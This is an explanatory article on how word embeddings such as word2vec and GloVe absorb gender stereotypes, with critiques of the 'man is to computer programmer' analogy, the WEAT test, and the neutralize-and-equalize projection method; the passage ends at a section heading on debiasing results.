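# Removing gender bias from word embeddings: the projection method, what it leaves behind, and why it carries over poorly to machine translation

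## What are word embeddings, and how do they come to carry gender stereotypes?

A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, called a vector. Programs that search, classify or translate text need words in numerical form, and from 2013 onwards it became common to have an algorithm learn these vectors from large amounts of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, which makes embeddings useful but also means that the way people write about women and men affects the vectors for words such as "nurse" and "architect", which have no gender by definition. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed this for a popular set of vectors and proposed finding the direction in the vector space that separates words like "she" from words like "he", then removing it from the vectors of words that should be neutral.

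### Learning a vector from a word's neighbours

Word embeddings are based on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth formulated it in the 1950s. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with "ongchoi", a word few English readers know. A reader who sees ongchoi described as sautéed with garlic, served over rice and dressed with salty sauces, and who has seen spinach and chard described in the same ways, can guess that it is a leafy green. The reader can do this without ever having seen "ongchoi" and "spinach" in the same sentence.

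The simplest way to represent a word as numbers is to count how often other words occur near it. In Jurafsky and Martin's Wikipedia counts, "computer" occurs near "digital" 1,670 times, "data" 1,683 times and "pie" 5 times. For "information" the same three counts are 3,325, 3,982 and 5, and for "cherry" they are 2, 8 and 442. Each word's three counts form a vector. A full vector has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands, and most entries are zero.

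Two later algorithms produce much shorter vectors, typically of 300 numbers. The first is word2vec. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described two versions of it, one that predicts a word from its neighbours and one, the skip-gram model, that predicts the neighbours from the word. In the skip-gram model, every word has two vectors, one for when it is the central word and one for when it is a neighbour. The estimated probability that a given neighbour will appear rises with the dot product of the central word's vector and the neighbour's vector (the sum of the products of their matching entries). Training on the text adjusts the vectors so that real neighbours score higher. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) avoided scoring the whole vocabulary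 each time by training the model to distinguish each real neighbour from a few words drawn at random. Two words with the same neighbours must score well against the same neighbour vectors, so training makes their own vectors similar.

The second algorithm, GloVe, starts from a table of how often each pair of words occurs together in the whole corpus. It fits the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of the pair's count. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, arrived at this by looking at ratios of probabilities. In their corpus, "solid" is 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", while the ratio for "gas" is 0.085. The ratios for "water" and "fashion", which do not help to tell ice from steam, are 1.36 and 0.96. Taking logarithms turns a ratio into a subtraction, so the difference between the vectors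 for "ice" and "steam" reflects what distinguishes the two words. Likewise, the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he" reflects which words occur at different rates near the two pronouns.

### Cosine, direction and projection

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. With the three counts above, "digital" and "information" have a dot product of 12,254,481 and lengths of about 2,371 and 5,188, which gives a cosine of 0.996. For "cherry" and "information", the cosine is 0.018. The counts for "information" are about twice those for "digital", but the cosine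 depends only on the proportions among each word's counts. Bolukbasi and colleagues first rescale every vector to length 1, so the cosine equals the dot product.

Subtracting one vector from another gives a third, and one can read that third vector as a direction. The vector for "she" minus the vector for "he", rescaled to length 1, is the simplest version of a gender direction, the line along which such pairs differ most consistently. Call it g. For any word vector w, the dot product w · g is a single number for how far the word leans towards "she" (positive) or "he" (negative). The projection of w onto g is the part of w that lies along that line, and the rest is what remains after subtracting it:

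projection = (w · g) g

remainder = w − (w · g) g

As an invented example, suppose vectors had only two entries, with g = (1, 0) and "nurse" = (0.6, 0.8). The lean of "nurse" would be 0.6, its projection (0.6, 0) and its remainder (0, 0.8). The remainder has no lean, since its dot product with g is zero. In a real embedding of 300 dimensions, the remainder can still resemble some words and differ from others along the other 299 dimensions.

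When Bolukbasi and colleagues projected the names of occupations onto the she–he direction in word2vec vectors trained on Google News, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female extreme, and "maestro", "skipper" and "philosopher" were among those at the male extreme. The order was similar in GloVe vectors trained on web pages, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical order. So the pattern is not specific to one algorithm or one news corpus.

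### Why pair counts mislead

In the embedding, "nurse" lies closer to the female words, but not because people often write "female nurse". Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" many times more frequent than "male quarterback". Writers mention gender when it is unexpected. Anyone who judged by these phrases alone would conclude that nurses are more likely to be male than quarterbacks are.

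According to the 2016 paper, embeddings rest on second-order patterns, which link words through the other words they both appear near. "Ongchoi" and "spinach" can have similar vectors because both appear near "garlic" and "rice", a link that counting how often the two words appear together could miss. If texts about nurses use much the same surrounding vocabulary as texts about women, the vector for "nurse" will move towards those for "she" and "mother", whether or not anybody writes "female nurse". Deleting the sentences that state a stereotype would therefore not be enough to clean a corpus, because most of the evidence for the association is in other sentences.

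### The Word Embedding Association Test

Gender bias in embeddings can be measured by how far a word's vector lies along a gender direction, or by a test that needs no such direction. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), adapted from the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment in which people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. People are quicker when they already associate the paired categories, such as flowers and pleasant words. WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

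The test compares two equally large sets of target words (X and Y) by their closeness to attribute words, which also come in two sets (A and B). X might be male first names, Y female first names, A words about careers and B words about family. For a single word w, the association is

s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B)

and the test statistic is the sum of these associations over X minus their sum over Y. It is large when male names sit nearer to career words than to family words and female names do so less, or not at all. Dividing the difference between the two *average* associations by the standard deviation across all the target words gives an effect size, d. Its maximum is 2, which it reaches when every word in X has one score and every word in Y has another.

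The permutation test then measures how often an arbitrary grouping of the names would produce a difference this large. It pools X and Y, splits the pool into two new halves, recomputes the statistic and repeats. The p-value is the share of splits that give a larger statistic than the original grouping. (Caliskan and colleagues describe swapping the attribute words in their text, but their formula swaps the target words.) Eight male and eight female names allow 12,870 splits, few enough to try them all. For long lists, a random sample of splits is enough. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) used 100,000.

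Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on ready-made GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, using word lists from earlier psychological studies. Three of their tests concern gender.

| Target words | Attribute words | d in the embedding | p | d in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male vs female names | Career vs family | 1.81 | 0.001 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics vs arts | Male vs female terms | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.82 |
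| Science vs arts | Male vs female terms | 1.24 | 0.01 | 1.47 |

The effect sizes in the last two columns aren't directly comparable, because the human studies measure spread among participants (91 in the science test and tens of thousands in the other two), while the embedding tests measure it among words, only sixteen per test. The borrowed word lists are a strength, since nobody picked them to make the vectors look biased. But *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises reading WEAT results with caution, because Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the test systematically overestimates bias. The direction of the three results is therefore more reliable than their size.

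The comparison with employment figures is perhaps more telling. Caliskan and colleagues measured how much closer the words for 50 occupations lay to female than to male terms, and found a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015 United States labour statistics. Their earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), says that they shortened job titles of several words to one, so that "chemical engineer" became "engineer", and dropped the titles they could not shorten this way. It also reports that word2vec vectors gave similar results throughout.

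A correlation of 0.90 means that the vectors closely track the actual gender make-up of these occupations. Part of what people call bias in an embedding is therefore accurate information about an unequal labour market, and removing the bias would remove that information too. The correlation does not show whether the vectors exaggerate the inequality, because association scores and percentages of workers are measured in different units.

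### Static and contextual embeddings

Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. All its senses share that vector, which is a problem for words like "will", a name and a verb, and "grandfather", a relative and a verb meaning to exempt from a new rule. Contextual embeddings, such as those of the language model BERT, are computed separately for each occurrence of a word, so "plumber" can have one vector after "she is a" and another after "he is a".

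Even if a word's vector can change with context, it may not change enough to overrule the stereotype. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, tested this with a Dutch BERT model that they trained from scratch. In short sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"), the vector for the occupation often stayed on the male side of the gender line despite the pronoun. This result comes from one model in one language.

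### From vectors to consequences

These stereotypes matter because embeddings are used outside research. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine someone searching the web for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory lists 127 nearly identical student pages that differ only in the names. Embeddings can improve this search because they relate "graduate research assistant" to "phd student", but they also place computing terms closer to male names than to female ones. If two pages differed only in the names "John" and "Mary", the search engine would rank John's higher, making women slightly harder to find in a field that has few of them.

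The example is hypothetical, and it doesn't distinguish two kinds of bias that the later evidence shows are different. Intrinsic bias is measured in the vectors themselves, by a projection or by WEAT. Extrinsic bias is measured in what a finished system does, such as how it orders search results, classifies or translates. Everything else the system has learned may amplify a bias in the vectors, leave it without effect, or supply the same stereotype from another source. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argue that the closeness of a word to "he" or "she" matters less than the risk that a program screening résumés will learn to prefer men from stereotyped cues, without using gender as such.

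### The parts of a translation model

Machine translation is a demanding test for extrinsic bias because many languages require a gender where English has none. A translator from English into Spanish must choose between "el doctor" and "la doctora" for "the doctor". A neural translation model first splits the source sentence into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It looks up each token's vector in an embedding table, a layer of the network that stores one vector per token. The encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, turns these into new vectors that also reflect the rest of the sentence. The decoder then writes the translation one token at a time. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2026) set out a design in which the decoder receives, at each step, the embedding of the word it has just produced, taken from a second table for the target language. Slides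 from the University of Oslo describe attention, a mechanism in most models that lets the decoder draw on the source tokens most relevant to the next word. The decoder may also use a third table at the output to score every candidate token. Some models use one table for two or all three of these jobs.

The vectors in such a table are static, even in a model whose other layers are contextual. "Nurse" has the same vector whether the sentence continues with "he" or "she", and only the encoder can combine that vector with information about the pronoun. This is why researchers could take a method designed for word2vec and try it on translation models.

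BLEU, the standard rough score for translations, measures how many of the words and short word sequences in a system's output, up to four words long, also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. Scores usually run from 0 to 100. BLEU is a poor measure of whether a system translates gender correctly, because writing "el doctor" for a woman gets only two words wrong in what may be a long sentence, and this hardly changes the score for a whole test set.

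## Does the "computer programmer" analogy show what it is said to show?

"Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", from the title of the 2016 paper, is probably the best-known example of gender bias in word embeddings, but it is weak evidence. The program that produced it cannot return "computer programmer" as the answer, so it would have given a different word even if the vectors were neutral. Removing this restriction doesn't settle the matter, because the program then tends to repeat a word from the question. The paper's better evidence comes from measurements that don't use analogies.

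### Solving an analogy by arithmetic

An analogy question gives three words and asks for a fourth: a is to b as c is to what? *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) contains a miniature case in which the arithmetic works exactly. Two numbers describe each word, the first in effect for royalty and the second for gender: man (−1, −1), woman (−1, 1), king (1, −1) and queen (1, 1). To find what is to "woman" as "king" is to "man", one subtracts "man" from "king" and adds "woman":

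king − man + woman = (1, −1) − (−1, −1) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1) = queen

In a real embedding the result almost never coincides with a word, so the program takes the word with the nearest vector. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, named this method 3CosAdd:

answer = the word d with the highest cos(d, b − a + c)

They also showed that, for vectors of length 1, the same word has the highest value of

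cos(d, b) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, c)

This second form is easier to interpret. The answer to the title analogy should be similar to "computer programmer" and "woman", and dissimilar to "man".

The standard test of the method is a set of 8,869 semantic and 10,675 grammatical questions that Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. They mention in parentheses that their search discards the words in the question. This does no harm in their test, where the four words of each analogy are always different (Athens, Greece, Oslo, Norway). But if the unbiased answer is one of the words in the question, the search cannot return it.

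### The generator of the 2016 paper

3CosAdd needs somebody to choose the third word, and a researcher looking for bias will choose words like "doctor". For their crowd study, Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore wrote a procedure that starts from "she" and "he" alone and scores whole pairs of words, x and y:

score(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if the distance between x and y is at most 1, otherwise 0

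A pair x and y scores highly if the difference between its two vectors is nearly parallel to the difference between "she" and "he", provided the two vectors are no more than 1 apart. For vectors of length 1, a distance of 1 means an angle of 60 degrees and a cosine of 0.5, so x and y have to be fairly similar. Without this limit, according to Bolukbasi and colleagues, the best female partner for the vast majority of words would be "her", since "her" is so much more feminine than a word picked at random. Levy and Goldberg had already found that a method based only on direction answered 14.5% of the questions on the 2013 test correctly, against 62.7% for 3CosAdd. Such a method is likely to match "king" with a feminine word unrelated to royalty.

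Bolukbasi and colleagues showed each of the 150 best pairs to ten crowd workers in the United States, who judged whether it made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. At least five workers rated 72 pairs as appropriate, among them "queen–king" and "convent–monastery". According to the paper, at least five rated 29 pairs as stereotyped, such as "sewing–carpentry" and "nurse–surgeon". (The second threshold looks like a mistake, because in the paper's full list of ratings, 29 pairs have six or more votes for "stereotype" and 38 have five or more.) About a third of the pairs, such as "pink–red", fell into neither group.

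The study shows that stereotyped pairs are among those most closely aligned with "she–he", along with pairs that differ in gender by definition. It doesn't show how common stereotypes are in the embedding as a whole, because the workers saw only the top 150 of the almost 350 million pairs that the 26,377-word vocabulary can form.

### An answer the program cannot return

*Fair Is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2020) pointed out that excluding input words from the possible answers affects tests for bias. The original word2vec program, the widely used gensim library and the code of Bolukbasi and colleagues all exclude them, so none can produce "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", which is arguably what an unbiased embedding should give. Nissim and colleagues changed the code to allow input words and tried some famous analogy questions on the same Google News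 vectors. They also ran the 2016 generator, giving it the first word of the pair and then also removing its vocabulary limit.

| Question | 3CosAdd, standard | 3CosAdd, input words allowed | 2016 generator, standard | 2016 generator, restrictions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor | midwife | gynecologist |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor | nurse | nurse |
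| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer | no answer | schoolteacher |

In its standard form, the generator can't answer the last question, because Bolukbasi and colleagues started from the 50,000 most frequent words and "computer programmer" ranks 57,255th. They obtained the title analogy with 3CosAdd, so it wasn't among the 150 pairs the crowd rated. "Gynecologist", at rank 51,839, was also missing from their vocabulary, so the generator returned "midwife" instead.

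Allowing input words makes almost no difference to the generator. If x and y are the same word, their difference is zero and has no direction, so the pair scores 0. "Doctor" therefore had practically no chance of coming first, so the repeated "nurse" in the table does not independently confirm bias.

The table also shows that the answer depends on the wording. "Nurse" is the standard answer for "he" and "she", but with "man" and "woman" 3CosAdd returns "gynecologist". In the preprint of their article, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) note that "obstetrician" and "midwife" are also among the ten best answers to that question. The patients in these occupations are women, so the arithmetic may reflect a relation between doctors and patients. The same vectors complete "man is to doctor as dog is to" with "veterinarian", which fits this reading because veterinarians treat dogs.

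Other settings also change the answer. Nissim and colleagues got "doctors", "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist" and "woman" as answers to one question by changing only the generator's vocabulary and distance limit. A researcher who expects bias can find an example of it among such results. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper on racial bias by Manzini and colleagues, who had accidentally run their query backwards. Their program had linked "caucasian" with "criminal" and "black" with "police", but they looked further down the list of answers, still found what seemed to be a racist analogy, and published it in reverse. They corrected the error in later versions.

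### The cost of allowing input words

If allowing input words simply made the test fairer, it should do little damage to analogies that have a correct answer. In fact it ruins most of them. On the 2013 test, the preprint by Nissim and colleagues reports a fall in the accuracy of 3CosAdd from 0.74 to 0.21. (The published article gives the average over the test's 14 categories, which falls from 0.71 to 0.21.) Usually the program just repeats the second word of the question and answers that man is to king as woman is to king. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, had found much the same with vectors trained on other text: without the exclusion, the answer was the third word of the question in 93% of cases and the second in 5%. (The formula adds the second and third words and subtracts the first, so swapping the second and third does not change the answer.)

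This complicates the critique. When 3CosAdd returns "doctor" for "woman", the result does not show that the embedding is unbiased, just as the answer "king" does not show that the embedding lacks the relation between "king" and "queen".

One can work out how high the bar is from cosines that Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) report in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*. "Computer programmer" has a cosine of 1 with itself, while "homemaker" has a cosine of 0.50 with it. To win, "homemaker" must make up the missing 0.50 by being closer to "woman" and further from "man":

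(homemaker − computer programmer) · (woman − man) > 0.50

The difference in the first bracket has length 1. Since "man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.77, the difference in the second has length 0.68. A dot product above 0.50 then requires a cosine of at least 0.74 between the two differences. Zhang and colleagues compared the differences within the ten pairs that define gender in the 2016 paper, such as "she–he" and "daughter–son", and found an average cosine of 0.5 between them. "Homemaker" could therefore outscore "computer programmer" only if the difference between those two words matched the difference between "woman" and "man" more closely than the defining pairs match one another on average. Even a heavily stereotyped embedding could score "computer programmer" higher.

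Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, found the same imbalance in forty other relations. The similarity between the two words of a pair contributes much more to the 3CosAdd score than the agreement between the directions of different pairs. They then measured the directions separately, checking whether those of correctly matched pairs (France–Paris, China–Beijing) are closer to parallel than those of the same words paired at random. For many relations they were, so an embedding can encode a relation consistently even when unrestricted 3CosAdd fails to find it.

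The exclusion guarantees a different word and lifting it makes the same word very likely, so neither version is a good detector of bias. Nissim and colleagues don't argue that "doctor" proves the vectors fair, though they call the unrestricted answers "arguably less biased". They mainly argue that it is unfair to call an embedding biased for not returning a word that the program excludes, and the loss of accuracy doesn't weaken that argument.

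### Similarity or gender?

Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that the title analogy has nothing to do with gender. The analogy is solved by finding the word closest to b − a + c, where a is "man", b is "computer programmer" and c is "woman". If a and c are nearly the same vector, they almost cancel, and the answer will be a word close to b. "Man" and "woman" are each other's nearest neighbours in the Google News vectors. "Computer programmer" and "homemaker" are also close, with a cosine of 0.50, compared with an average of 0.13 for random pairs of words. The same arithmetic completes "man is to apple as woman is to" with "apples". With "man" and "woman" as the first pair, 3CosAdd correctly completed 22% of 550 word pairs that have no connection with gender, including 76% of the plurals.

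This shows that a sensible-looking answer need not reflect the relation in the question, but it does not rule out that gender helped produce "homemaker". If only similarity counted, the answer would be the nearest neighbour of "computer programmer", whatever the other two words were. Linzen recommends reporting this neighbour as a baseline (for plurals it is the right answer 70% of the time), but Zhang and colleagues do not give it for the title analogy. "Homemaker" is also the occupation furthest towards "she" in this embedding, so swapping "man" for "woman" probably raised its score more than that of most other candidates. This may well be why it came first among the words similar to "computer programmer".

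Their objection to the generator is weaker. They say its distance limit forces the two words to be alike, so it simply returns similar pairs. But the limit only decides which pairs are admitted, and the ranking then depends on direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared their generator with one that works like 3CosAdd, leaving out gendered words. The 3CosAdd-like version gave pairs like "seventh–sixth" and "east–west", which are similar but have little to do with gender. Their own generator gave "volleyball–football" and "interior designer–architect". It also produced fewer stereotyped pairs after debiasing, which would be hard to explain if the stereotyped pairs came only from its restrictions.

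### What the 2016 paper shows without analogies

These critics dispute the analogy as proof of bias, but none claims that embeddings are free of it. Nissim and colleagues say that embeddings contain human biases that need attention. Gonen and Goldberg consider the bias deeper than the 2016 paper assumed, though they dismiss stereotyped analogies as "party tricks".

The exclusion cannot have affected several of Bolukbasi and colleagues' findings, because they did not involve searching for a missing word. The order of occupations between "she" and "he", and its agreement between word2vec and GloVe, come from projections. The crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was correlated moderately with the projections (rank correlation 0.51). The average absolute cosine between 327 occupations and the gender direction was 0.08, which is modest given that two random directions in 300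 dimensions would average about 0.05. This suggests that the evidence for bias comes more from the pattern among occupations than from the size of their average association with gender.

Another of their checks deserves more attention than the analogies get, because workers supplied the words, which left the researchers much less room to select striking examples. The workers listed words that are gendered by definition and words that are gendered by stereotype. The researchers kept the 100 most frequent of each kind and predicted each word's gender by whether its vector was closer to "she" or to "he". The predictions were right for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones, where guessing would get about half.

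Projections also have a weakness, because the result for a single word can depend on which pair of words is used to represent gender. Zhang and colleagues scored 320 occupations with each of the ten defining pairs, and only about a quarter of the occupations leaned toward the same gender with all ten. With "she" and "he" as the pair, "surgeon" came out as male and "surgeons" as female. A projection is therefore poor evidence about one occupation, but more reliable as evidence of a pattern across many.

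## How does the projection method work, and what did its authors show?

A single pair such as "she" and "he" gives unstable results for individual words, so Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs into one gender direction. Hard debiasing, the main method of their 2016 paper, removes this direction from every word on a list of neutral words and then makes gendered pairs symmetrical. The geometry guarantees that each neutral word is equally close to both words in such a pair. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed little beyond that, because most of their tests measure something the geometry already determines.

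### Ten pairs, one direction

The ten pairs are woman–man, girl–boy, gal–guy, female–male, mother–father, daughter–son, Mary–John and the pronouns she–he, her–his and herself–himself. If the words in each pair differed only by a fixed gender component, all ten difference vectors would be the same. The vectors differ because some words have other senses ("man the station"), each pair has its own associations, and word counts in any corpus are partly random.

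Principal component analysis finds the direction that such a set of vectors has most in common. For the pairs (x₁, y₁) to (x₁₀, y₁₀), it picks the vector g of length 1 that gives the largest value of

((x₁ − y₁) · g)² + ((x₂ − y₂) · g)² + … + ((x₁₀ − y₁₀) · g)²

Because of the squares, −g would do equally well, so whether positive numbers mean female or male is a matter of convention. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that g accounts for most of the variation among the ten differences, and for far more than any other component. This fits the average cosine of 0.5 that Zhang and colleagues found between the differences. If the cosine between any two differences were exactly 0.5, g would account for 55% of the variation ((1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10). If the ten directions were random, it would account for between 10% and 15%. So the pairs share a direction, but a good part of the difference between their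 members lies outside it.

### Which words count as neutral

The simplest way to use a gender direction is to remove it from every word's vector. Schmidt (2015), in *Rejecting the gender binary*, had already done this with a word2vec model trained on about 14 million student reviews of university teachers. From each vector, Schmidt subtracted the part along the he–she direction and then the part along man–woman. In the original vectors, "bubbly" and "ditzy" were among the twenty words nearest to "she". Afterwards, both dropped out of the twenty, "he" became the nearest word, and "guy" rose from 1,826th place to about sixth. Schmidt wanted to explore what language would look like without patterns of gender, and making "he" and "she" near synonyms suits that purpose, but a search engine or a translator has to distinguish them.

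Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore listed the words that are gendered by definition and treated all others as neutral. They searched the dictionary database WordNet for words whose definitions contain any of fourteen terms, such as "woman", "son" or "husband", and chose 218 of the several hundred results by hand. They left out "mating" because its definition contains both "male" and "female" and the word isn't specific to either. They counted all clothing as neutral, since people of every gender wear any given garment, and treated doubtful cases as neutral too. They call the choice subjective and say it should ideally depend on the application. The list includes "lion", "feminism", "handyman" and "beard", although they mention bearded women as an exception to the last.

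The 218 gender-specific words come from the reduced vocabulary of 26,377. To cover all 3 million words and phrases in the Google News vectors, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the reduced vocabulary and applied it to the rest, which expanded the list to 6,449. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time in cross-validation, but labelling every word neutral would be right 99.2% of the time. A more informative measure is the F-score, which combines the share of gendered words the classifier found with the share of its finds that were correct. It was only 0.63 out of 1. The code the researchers released includes a shorter list of 1,441 gender-specific words.

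Errors in the list matter because the list determines which words the method changes. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) found "wolf cub" and "Au Lait" on the extended list. They also say that "godfather" is missing from it, though the word is among the 218 printed in the 2016 paper. Using the list, they applied the projection to word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia and counted how many strongly gendered analogies remained. The method is meant to keep appropriate analogies and remove stereotyped ones, but only 16.5% of the appropriate ones remained, compared with 80.0% of the stereotyped ones.

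They then kept the projection and changed only how words are chosen. Their rule adds a second direction, computed from stereotyped pairs such as "doctor–midwife", and neutralizes a word only if it leans further along this direction than along the gender direction. With this rule, 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones remained. The comparison somewhat favours their rule, because its second direction is computed from stereotyped analogies like those in the test, while the 2016 list was made for different vectors. Even so, a gap this large between two runs of the same projection means the choice of words can matter more than the projection itself.

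Other researchers have relied on human judgement throughout. For *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019), two annotators reviewed the 3,000 most frequent English words and agreed that 1,031 were neutral. The paper separates these from 166 stereotyped professions, whereas the 2016 method puts "nurse" and "table" in the same category.

### Neutralize and equalize

Hard debiasing changes the vectors in two steps. The first, neutralize, subtracts from each neutral word w its projection onto g and rescales the remainder to length 1:

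new w = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. The second step, equalize, takes a gendered pair and gives its members the same vector except for gender. For "she" and "he":

m = (she + he) / 2

s = m − (m · g) g

new she = s + √(1 − |s|²) g

new he = s − √(1 − |s|²) g

Here m is the midpoint of the pair, and s is the part of m perpendicular to g. Both words' new vectors include s, and the square root is the amount of g needed to bring each back to length 1.

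An invented example with three coordinates shows why both steps are necessary. The first coordinate is the gender direction, so g = (1, 0, 0), and positive values mean female.

| Stage | nurse | she | he | nurse · she | nurse · he |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (0.36, 0.48, 0.80) | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.768 | 0.424 |
| After neutralizing | (0, 0.514, 0.857) | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.514 | 0.686 |
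| After equalizing | (0, 0.514, 0.857) | (0.714, 0, 0.7) | (−0.714, 0, 0.7) | 0.600 | 0.600 |

At first, "nurse" is much closer to "she". Neutralizing sets its first coordinate to 0 and divides the other two by 0.933, the length of the remaining vector. This leaves "nurse" closer to "he", because "he" has a larger third coordinate than "she". Equalizing removes this difference. The midpoint of the pair is (0.1, 0, 0.7), so s = (0, 0, 0.7), and the first coordinate of each equalized word has size √(1 − 0.49) = 0.714. The dot products of "nurse" with "she" and "he" are then both 0.7 × 0.857 = 0.600.

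This always works because "she" and "he" have the same s after equalizing, so the difference between them is a multiple of g. A neutral word n has no component along g, so n · (she − he) = 0, which means n · she = n · he. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between n and "she" is 2 − 2(n · she), and likewise for "he", so n is also equally distant from both.

Equalizing starts from the midpoint because both words in a pair can lie on the same side of zero. In the Google News vectors, "male" and "female" both lean towards the female side, "female" more strongly. If the method gave both words the same s and rescaled their leans without first centring them, their vectors would be identical.

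Equalizing can remove useful distinctions along with stereotypes, as Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge. In the original vectors, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and equalizing removes this stereotype. But it also removes the information that one can grandfather a regulation but not grandmother it, which a program that predicts text might need.

It also covers only the pairs that somebody has chosen to equalize. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved a stronger result about the projection, but under conditions that hard debiasing does not meet. Word2vec's skip-gram model and GloVe in effect compress a large table of how strongly words are associated in the text. If the compression loses nothing, and each word's two vectors (one as a central word, one as a neighbour) are proportional, then projecting out the differences between chosen pairs gives the same result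 as training on a text in which every other word is equally associated with both members of each pair. This also requires removing the whole space that the ten differences span, which can have up to ten dimensions, from vectors that have not been rescaled. Bolukbasi and colleagues rescale the vectors to length 1 and remove only the single direction g. Even when the conditions hold, the proof does not cover other pairs. "Policewoman" and "policeman" may differ in a way that "woman" and "man" do not, so a word that is equally associated with "woman" and "man" can still be more strongly associated with "policeman" than with "policewoman", or the reverse.

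### Soft debiasing

The 2016 paper also offers a gentler method, which came first. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, a workshop paper from June of that year, describe a version of it and no hard debiasing. Soft debiasing multiplies every vector by the same matrix T, which it chooses so as to minimize

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

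W contains the vectors of all words, N those of the neutral words, and B the gender direction. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. The first term penalizes damage to the embedding, measured by how much the dot products between words change. The second penalizes any gender lean that remains in the neutral words. The number λ sets the balance between the two, and the July version of the paper uses 0.2.

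For the workshop paper, crowd workers suggested 438 words likely to reflect gender stereotypes, such as "manager" and "nurse". Bolukbasi and colleagues used 350 of them to compute the transformation T and kept 88 for testing. Among the 88, the variance of the projections onto he–she fell from 0.02 to 0.001, so a typical word's lean toward "he" or "she" shrank from about 0.14 to 0.03. The variance for randomly chosen other words hardly changed (0.005 before, 0.0055 after). The transformation therefore also reduced bias in stereotyped words it had not been fitted to, though only along the he–she direction.

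A large λ can't make soft debiasing quite identical to the hard method, although Bolukbasi and colleagues say it does. Soft debiasing applies the same matrix T to "she" and "he" as to "nurse", and tens of thousands of neutral words point in every direction of a 300-dimensional space. The second term can therefore reach zero only if T erases the gender direction altogether, which removes it from "she" and "he" as well. At that extreme, the method resembles Schmidt's. At λ = 0.2, soft debiasing removed fewer stereotyped analogies than hard debiasing, and most later work has concentrated on the hard version.

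### DirectBias

To measure how far neutral words lean along g, Bolukbasi and colleagues define

DirectBias = average of |cos(w, g)|ᶜ over all neutral words w

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, the measure is the average size of the lean, and "nurse" in the example above would count as 0.36. The figure of 0.08 for the 327 occupations uses c = 1. With c = 0, every word counts as 1 unless its lean is exactly zero. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest this setting for cases such as university admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable. But virtually every word in an untreated embedding has some lean, so untreated embeddings would all score close to 1.

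DirectBias measures how strongly words lean toward a gender, but not which one. An embedding in which all occupations lean male can have the same score as one in which half lean male and half lean female, although the two would affect a job search quite differently. The neutralize step sets a word's lean to zero by construction. DirectBias can therefore show that an embedding has a problem along g, but a score of zero after neutralizing only confirms that the subtraction was done correctly.

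### The results after debiasing

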